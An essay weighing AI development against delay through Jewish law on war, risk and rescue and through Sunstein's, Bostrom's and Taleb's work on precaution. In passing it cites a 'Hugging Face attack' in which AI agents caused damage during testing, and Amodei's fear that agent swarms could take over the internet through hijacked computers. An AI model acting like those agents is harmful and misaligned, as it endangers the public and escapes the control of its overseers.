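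An AI catastrophe is not certain, so the developer has a better claim to this defence than the army. But Bleich adds that the Tosafot disallowed it where the possible result is a capital crime, and killing is one. The law of damages is also strict about accidents. Under the Mishnah, a person must pay in full for an injury he causes, even unintentionally or in his sleep.

### One sixth of the world

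Bleich also relies on Shevuot 35b, which concerns a government that kills a sixth of the world's people. In his translation, the Talmud says that such a government "is not culpable". My Jewish Learning's *Jewish Law and Nuclear Warfare* overstates this when it says the passage "explicitly prohibits" a war that kills more than a sixth of the population, because the ban on killing more is an inference.

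The passage is an odd basis for a law of war. The Talmud derives the fraction from Song of Songs 8:12, where Solomon gets a thousand and the keepers of his vineyard get two hundred, one sixth of the total. The Tosafot took the saying to limit a Jewish king who starts an optional war. Bleich extended the limit to other nations, even when they are defending themselves, because the Torah never commands them to fight and so their wars are at most permitted. He thought a nuclear war would very likely exceed the limit. The Chatam Sofer also forbade a war that would wipe out a sixth of a single nation.

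A sixth of the world's population is now more than 1.3 billion people. Anyone who cites this passage in favour of caution has to explain why a ruler should escape blame for so many deaths. The passage also concerns wars that will probably kill on that scale, not wars with a small chance of doing so. The later commentaries do support the view that the number of victims can by itself make an otherwise lawful war unlawful, which weakens Bleich's own claim that scale only magnifies the problem.

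Other writers thought that nuclear weapons had changed the problem. In JTA's *Orthodox Rabbi Says He Will Appoint Commission to Explore Halachic Implications*, Rabbi Klaperman calls the weapons' destructive power a "quantum leap". *Confronting Omnicide* (Landes, 1991) collects Jewish essays on weapons that could kill everyone. Jakobovits, Bleich and Walter Wurzburger wrote on Jewish law, and Edward Teller, a physicist who helped develop the hydrogen bomb, also contributed an essay.

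Another contributor, Reuven Kimelman, wrote *A Jewish understanding of war and its limits*. In *Between the Bible and the Holocaust*, Joseph David (2004) later criticised him for judging weapons of mass destruction by the ordinary ethics of war, which covers whether a country may start a war and how its soldiers may fight. David thinks these weapons need to be judged on a different basis. The same disagreement could arise over AI. Someone who sides with Kimelman could start from the laws about fire and railings, while someone who sides with David would doubt that rules for local accidents can cover the end of humanity.

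The rabbis also disagreed about whether a country may own weapons that it is never permitted to use. Bleich and My Jewish Learning allow it to threaten retaliation as a deterrent. Jakobovits thought a threat was futile if nobody had the right to carry it out, but Grossman replies that the enemy cannot be sure of that. The distinction between having and using is less helpful for AI. A stored bomb does nothing until someone sets it off, but an AI system can cause harm while its developers are only testing it, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

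### Who may decide for the public

The Mishnah, in Sefaria's *Discretionary War*, lets a king lead the people into an optional war only with the consent of the Sanhedrin, a court of seventy-one judges. Maimonides, quoted in Sefaria's *War and Halacha*, lets the king act alone in a war that the Torah commands, including defence against an attacker. A king who wants to fight for more territory or a greater reputation must ask the court.

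Kimelman (2024), in *Judaism and the Laws of War*, regards the Sanhedrin as the people's representative. Because a ruler has his own interest in a war, a more disinterested body must check his arguments before he endangers the population. That body must also consider all the destruction that victory would require, not only its own side's losses. Bleich also requires approval from God through the *urim ve-tumim*, the oracle on the high priest's breastplate, a condition that no modern government could meet.

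Even a king's authority to send soldiers into battle is exceptional. hebrewbible.app's *Halakhah su Deuteronomio 20:78* reports that the *Minchat Chinukh* asks how the Torah can command a war at all, when danger to life suspends nearly every other commandment. This authority is therefore weak support for letting a government take similar risks with its citizens in peacetime.

Authority is no easier to find for a non-Jewish government. A Hebrew lesson from Asif (2021) raises the question of how a king of England could lawfully have sent his people to conquer India, since other nations have no Sanhedrin. Its answer begins with Naftali Tzvi Yehuda Berlin, a nineteenth-century head of the Volozhin yeshiva, who held that God punishes killing when people ought to treat one another as brothers, but that war is different. An AI company is not at war, so it cannot rely on this argument.

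No Sanhedrin exists today. A responsum on nuclear war from the CCAR, an organisation of American Reform rabbis, concludes that its absence puts greater restraints on optional wars. Another CCAR responsum, *NYP no. 5762.8*, argues that the old law of kings and war can still guide a modern non-Jewish government. If that is right, and Kimelman is right about what the court was for, an elected legislature could reasonably take the Sanhedrin's place. A company could not, because it stands to profit from the risk and nobody has chosen it to represent the public.

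Under Karo's rule, a doctor who treats patients without a court's permission must pay for any injury he causes, even if he is an expert. If he has permission and makes a mistake, he is exempt in human courts but still answers to Heaven. He may practise only if he is competent and nobody better is available. A government that licensed AI companies could similarly limit their liability for honest mistakes, but a licence would not excuse them from being careful. The comparison is limited because the doctor's patient is already ill and stands to gain from the treatment, while many people endangered by an AI system would gain little from it.

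Authorities can also stop people from competing dangerously. Sefaria's *Crazy Talmud Stories #3* includes a passage from Yoma about priests who raced up the ramp of the Temple altar for the right to clear its ashes. One priest lost by a few steps and stabbed the winner. The sages thought this was a freak event and let the races continue. When a priest later broke his leg, they saw that the race itself was dangerous and replaced it with a lottery. A government could regulate a race between AI companies in the same way, but it could not wait for a second disaster before acting, as the sages did, if the first might kill everyone.

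A legislature represents only its own country, but an AI catastrophe could kill people everywhere. Nadav Berman's *Jewish Law, Techno-Ethics, and Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020) cites the principle that "the law of the kingdom is law", under which Jewish law recognises the authority of non-Jewish states. Berman notes that some twentieth-century rabbis extended this recognition to the United Nations and international law, though others would not let it constrain national security. He argues that Jewish law should take international rules on autonomous weapons into account, and the same argument could cover a treaty on advanced AI. Governments could use such a treaty to decide jointly which risks to allow, but countries that did not sign it would face the same danger.

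## When both building AI and delaying it carry danger

Even a treaty that every country signed would leave some danger, because people might die of diseases that a faster AI industry could have cured. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) raises this objection against precaution in general. He criticizes the strong form of the precautionary principle, under which even speculative evidence of a risk calls for regulation, whatever the cost. He argues that this principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Requiring years of tests before allowing a new medicine protects some patients from bad drugs, but others die waiting for good ones. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal instead. Sunstein also cites an estimate that every $7.25 million spent on regulation causes one death, because the spending makes people poorer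 and poorer people tend to die sooner. By that estimate, which he does not vouch for, a $200 million safety rule might cause almost thirty deaths.

He thinks people miss this because they look at one risk at a time. They mind losing what they have more than missing a gain, and many assume that nature is harmless unless people interfere with it. He accepts the weak form of the principle, since people reasonably buy smoke alarms without proof that there will be a fire.

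### Danger on both sides

The stringency rule escapes part of the objection because it compares danger with *prohibition*. Someone who pours away uncovered wine loses only the wine. If he were dying of thirst and had nothing else to drink, he would be in danger either way, and Chullin 10a would not settle what he should do. Unlike Sunstein's strong principle, the rule does not contradict itself, but it gives no answer when lives are at stake on both sides. The duty to save life does not settle the matter either, since a scientist who hopes to cure cancer and a regulator who hopes to prevent extinction can both appeal to it.

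One possible reason to favour delay is that a developer whose system killed people would have caused their deaths, while a regulator who delayed AI would only have failed to prevent some. Jewish law gives this distinction great weight, requiring a person to die rather than commit murder. But Leviticus 19:16 forbids standing idly by a neighbour's blood, and a government that stops researchers from working does more than stand by, so it has to count the deaths that delay would cause.

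It is less clear how heavily it should count them. When Yechezkel Landa forbade the autopsy in London, he ruled that a patient who might turn up later did not count as a present emergency. With AI, the patients are already in hospital, but the cure does not exist. In a similar case, Asher Weiss refused to let a researcher work on the Sabbath on a vaccine that was still months away. A cure that depends on an AI system nobody has built is even further off. Anyone who follows Landa in setting aside an AI catastrophe because it is speculative should be just as reluctant to act for the sake of a speculative cure.

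### When Jewish law lets people take a serious risk

The rabbis permitted some serious risks for the sake of wages, medical treatment and rescue. None of these rulings concerns AI, so applying them to AI means extending them.

The Talmud's labourer, who climbs a ramp or hangs from a tree (Bava Metzia 112a), takes his risk for wages he needs. Landa's responsum on hunting (*Noda BiYehuda*, second series, Yoreh De'ah 10) concerned a rich man who wanted to shoot the animals in his forests. Landa thought hunting for sport cruel, and remarked that the only hunters in the Torah are Nimrod and Esau. He also wrote that a poor man may face the danger of hunting to earn his living, just as merchants cross the sea, but a landowner may not. He distinguished killing a wild beast that comes into town, which protects people, from chasing it through its own forest.

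The labourer and the hunter endanger themselves. Moshe Feinstein, who allowed people to play ball professionally despite a small risk of injury, thought a player could also expose others to a remote danger, provided those others accepted it willingly.

The permission for dangerous treatment comes from Avodah Zarah 27b, which discusses whether a Jew may go to an idolatrous healer whom the sages suspected of killing his patients. The patient may go only if he will certainly die without treatment. The healer might cut short the little time the dying man has left, but the Talmud rules that people need not worry about so short a time. Its proof is II Kings 7, in which four lepers sit outside the gate of besieged Samaria. They will starve if they stay or enter the city, so they walk to the enemy camp, where the soldiers may kill them or feed them. They find the camp empty. To rely on this precedent,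 a patient must be facing death anyway and have a real chance of living longer.

The Radbaz dealt with rescue in two responsa. In one, a ruler threatens to kill a Jew unless another Jew lets the ruler cut off one of his own limbs. The Radbaz praised anyone who could bring himself to agree, but called him a "pious fool" if the amputation might kill him. In the other responsum, he held that a person must rescue someone when the risk to himself is small, but need not when the odds are even or worse. Later writers combine the two rulings into three grades of risk. A rescuer must take a slight risk, may decline a moderate one, and should not take a grave one.

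In the Jerusalem Talmud, Resh Lakish sets out to free a colleague from captivity and says that he will kill or be killed. Some medieval authorities inferred from this that a person must enter possible danger to save someone from certain danger, but the main codes omit this duty.

### The promise of a cure

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later.

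The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, turns this hope into the strongest case against delay. By superintelligence he means, roughly, AI far more capable than people. Writers who warn against it often compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks a better comparison is a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation, because about 170,000 people already die every day and everyone else will follow within decades. He supposes that people alive now have 40 more years on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent of people would die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 1 / 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that it kills everybody at once. Launching it raises life expectancy if

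(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. Bostrom does not recommend taking a risk that large. The figure only marks the point where the expected years balance, and it depends on the size of the prize. If the technology added just 20 years, the limit would fall to 33 per cent. In his more detailed models, where safety research makes a later launch less dangerous, the best delay is usually under ten years.

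In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the accelerationist position abhorrent in present circumstances. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expects people to cite the paper's calculations in support of acceleration and forget how much those calculations leave out. A respondent concedes that the paper considers only the interests of people alive today, and presents this as one part of a fuller moral view.

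The case of the lepers supports Bostrom less than his comparison with surgery suggests. Rashi explained that the dying patient in the Talmud has a day or two left, and Feinstein extended the category to about a year. Some 62 million people die each year (170,000 a day), less than 1 per cent of the world's population, so even by Feinstein's definition more than 99 per cent of people are not dying in the sense the Talmud requires. Bostrom could reply that everybody is dying, only more slowly. But the Talmud distinguishes a patient who might recover from one who will certainly die, and that distinction would be pointless if mortality alone were enough.

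The lepers also made the choice for themselves, and their walk put nobody in Samaria in greater danger. A woman with terminal cancer can likewise accept an experimental drug, because she risks only her own life. If her only hope were an AI system that might kill everyone, her consent would not cover her neighbours, however little time she had left. People not yet born matter too. In the Mishnah (Sanhedrin 4:5), judges warn witnesses in a capital case that they will answer for the blood of the accused man and his potential descendants. Bostrom leaves future generations out of this paper, but he notes his 2003 argument that even a very long delay could be worthwhile for their sake if it made extinction less likely.

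Much of the medical benefit may not require a dangerous system. A program that reads scans or predicts protein shapes can help patients without being able to run a company or write its own successor. Where such a program would do the job, a developer can't cite the needs of sick people to justify a more general one. But a narrow program isn't necessarily safe, since one that designs proteins might help someone make a pathogen. The rejuvenation Bostrom hopes for may also depend on general abilities that no narrow program has. Even then, new treatments would have to go through trials, so delaying AI by a year need not delay every cure by a year.

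### If a rival would build it anyway

Companies also defend rapid development as a way to prevent something worse. Anthropic argues that democracies, which already have a substantial lead in computing power, must lead in AI because whoever leads can shape its rules. A company that believes this sees itself as a rescuer, but unlike the Radbaz's rescuer, who risks his own life, it would risk the lives of the people it wants to save.

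The rescue may also fail as arithmetic. Suppose a careful company's system has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's has a 10 per cent chance. If the rival builds its system regardless, and the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is

1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5 per cent.

The careful company has added to the danger. These numbers are invented, but they show why being safer than a rival is not enough. A company must also stop the rival from building its system or make that system less dangerous. Amodei (2026) claims the latter in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, saying that competitors copy Anthropic's safety practices when recruits who turn them down cite those practices as the reason, and that carefully built AI can help defend people against AI that others build carelessly.

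The Talmud considers a version of the excuse that the harm would happen anyway. A man hands a cup of wine to a nazirite, who has vowed not to drink it (Avodah Zarah 6b). If they stand on opposite sides of a river, so that the nazirite could not have reached the wine himself, the man has broken the ban on putting a stumbling block before the blind. If the nazirite could have taken the wine himself, the man has not broken the ban, though many later authorities still forbid helping him. The *Mishneh La-Melekh*, an eighteenth-century commentary on Maimonides, limits this leniency. It holds that the man cannot excuse himself by pointing to another supplier who is bound by the same prohibition, because then two suppliers could each point to the other and neither would be guilty.

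AI companies in the same country are in much the same position as those two suppliers. The excuse is stronger against a foreign government that no shared law can restrain, but even then it shows only that holding back would achieve little, not that going ahead is safe. Landa's distinction about wild beasts also applies here. A company that studies a dangerous system somebody else has released is like a person dealing with a beast that has come into town, while one that builds a more dangerous system to study it is like a person who goes into the forest to find the beast.

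The evidence from the autumn of 2026 is mixed on whether the rivals really are unstoppable. *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, in The Indian Express, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all welcomed Amodei's call to slow down. Governments were less willing. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese side dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook".

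### Proposals to slow down

Amodei made that call in September 2026 for two reasons. Since the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors. The attack on Hugging Face had also convinced him that a swarm of agents that was more capable but no better behaved could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm might take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

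In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Today's models are capable enough for this, and he believes "an extra year or two" of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree to limit the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Training would continue under this plan. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he would not accept a slowdown that let China overtake the United States and its allies.

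Bostrom's figure for daily deaths gives a rough idea of how much good a delay would have to do. Suppose AI would have prevented every one of the 62 million deaths in a year, starting on its first day, which is far more than anyone can expect. Among 8 billion people, a year's delay would still save more lives than it cost if it cut the chance of extinction by more than

62,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 ≈ 0.8 percentage points.

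If AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, cutting the risk by 0.08 percentage points would be enough. Nobody can measure such a small change, and a badly run pause might not lower the risk at all.

Amodei and Bostrom disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because waiting a few years is often the best option in Bostrom's models. They differ over when to wait. Bostrom would move quickly until a company can build superintelligence and then pause briefly before its full release, while Amodei would slow the growth of AI capabilities. The Hugging Face attack supports Amodei on this point. Those agents did their damage during a test, so a pause that begins only when the dangerous system exists may come too late.

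On 30 November Amodei published his sequel, which called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed a law instead. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. Regulators could also block models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, though Amodei did not specify the levels. Anthropic had meanwhile delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

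Some of Amodei's critics want much more. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Representative Greg Casar calls for a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill for one. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included China. This is a good question because it separates his argument about rivals from his argument about benefits. If he would still refuse, rivals are not his real reason. Amodei also relies on his belief that Anthropic can build AI safely, which thezvi finds unexplained in the essay.

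### Whether irreversibility breaks the tie

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), Sunstein makes an exception for catastrophes. He supports precautions against worst-case outcomes because people underestimate enormous losses, politicians put off measures that must be paid for long before they bring benefits, and officials sometimes cannot assign any probability to the harm.

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) considers whether regulators should apply the "maximin" rule to AI, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in which option A brings either $100 or a bullet, option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist, and the odds are unknown. Most people would choose B, since an extra $50 is not worth the chance of being shot. Following John Rawls, Gardiner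 limits the rule to cases like this one, where people care little about what they give up. Sunstein thinks AI is different, because a society that eliminated its worst cases would also lose extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. He would have regulators ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it. This approach gives extinction special attention without requiring a ban.

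Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk, and his co-authors gave a stronger reply in a 2014 paper on genetically modified crops. They argued that ruin should be treated differently from ordinary loss. A gambler can win back a small loss by playing on, but one who has lost everything has nothing left to bet. Small chances of ruin also add up when people keep taking them, as they would if each new generation of AI carried one.

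Taleb and his co-authors apply their strict rule only to harm that could spread and destroy a whole system, and leave local harm to ordinary risk management. This largely answers the charge that precaution leads to paralysis. Delays in approving drugs can kill a great many people but not everybody, so a rule against ruin does not forbid both approval and delay.

The reply has two weaknesses. First, Sunstein observes that genetically modified crops now look like a badly dated example, which suggests that people can see ruin where there is none. Second, humanity may also face ruin without AI, for instance from an engineered pandemic. Bostrom thinks that such background risks are likely to grow and that a well-behaved superintelligence could reduce them. If he is right, a permanent ban would also risk extinction. A delay of a year or two adds much less background risk, so this objection applies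 mainly to a permanent ban.

Irreversibility alone does not settle whether to build AI or delay it. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. A patient who dies during a pause in AI development cannot be brought back, so a cure cannot always wait the way Maimonides let a sick baby's circumcision wait.

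Extinction differs from deaths caused by delay because it would leave nobody to correct the mistake, whereas people who survive an overlong delay can end it. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) describes this kind of precaution as buying an "option": regulators who know little about an irreversible harm accept losses now to keep the ability to prevent it later. That is a good reason to prefer a limited delay to an immediate launch when the danger is credible, but the delay is worthwhile only if researchers use the time to learn something and no rival uses it to build the same system. Patients who die in the meantime suffer the greatest loss, so a government that slows general AI should avoid slowing useful narrow medical systems.
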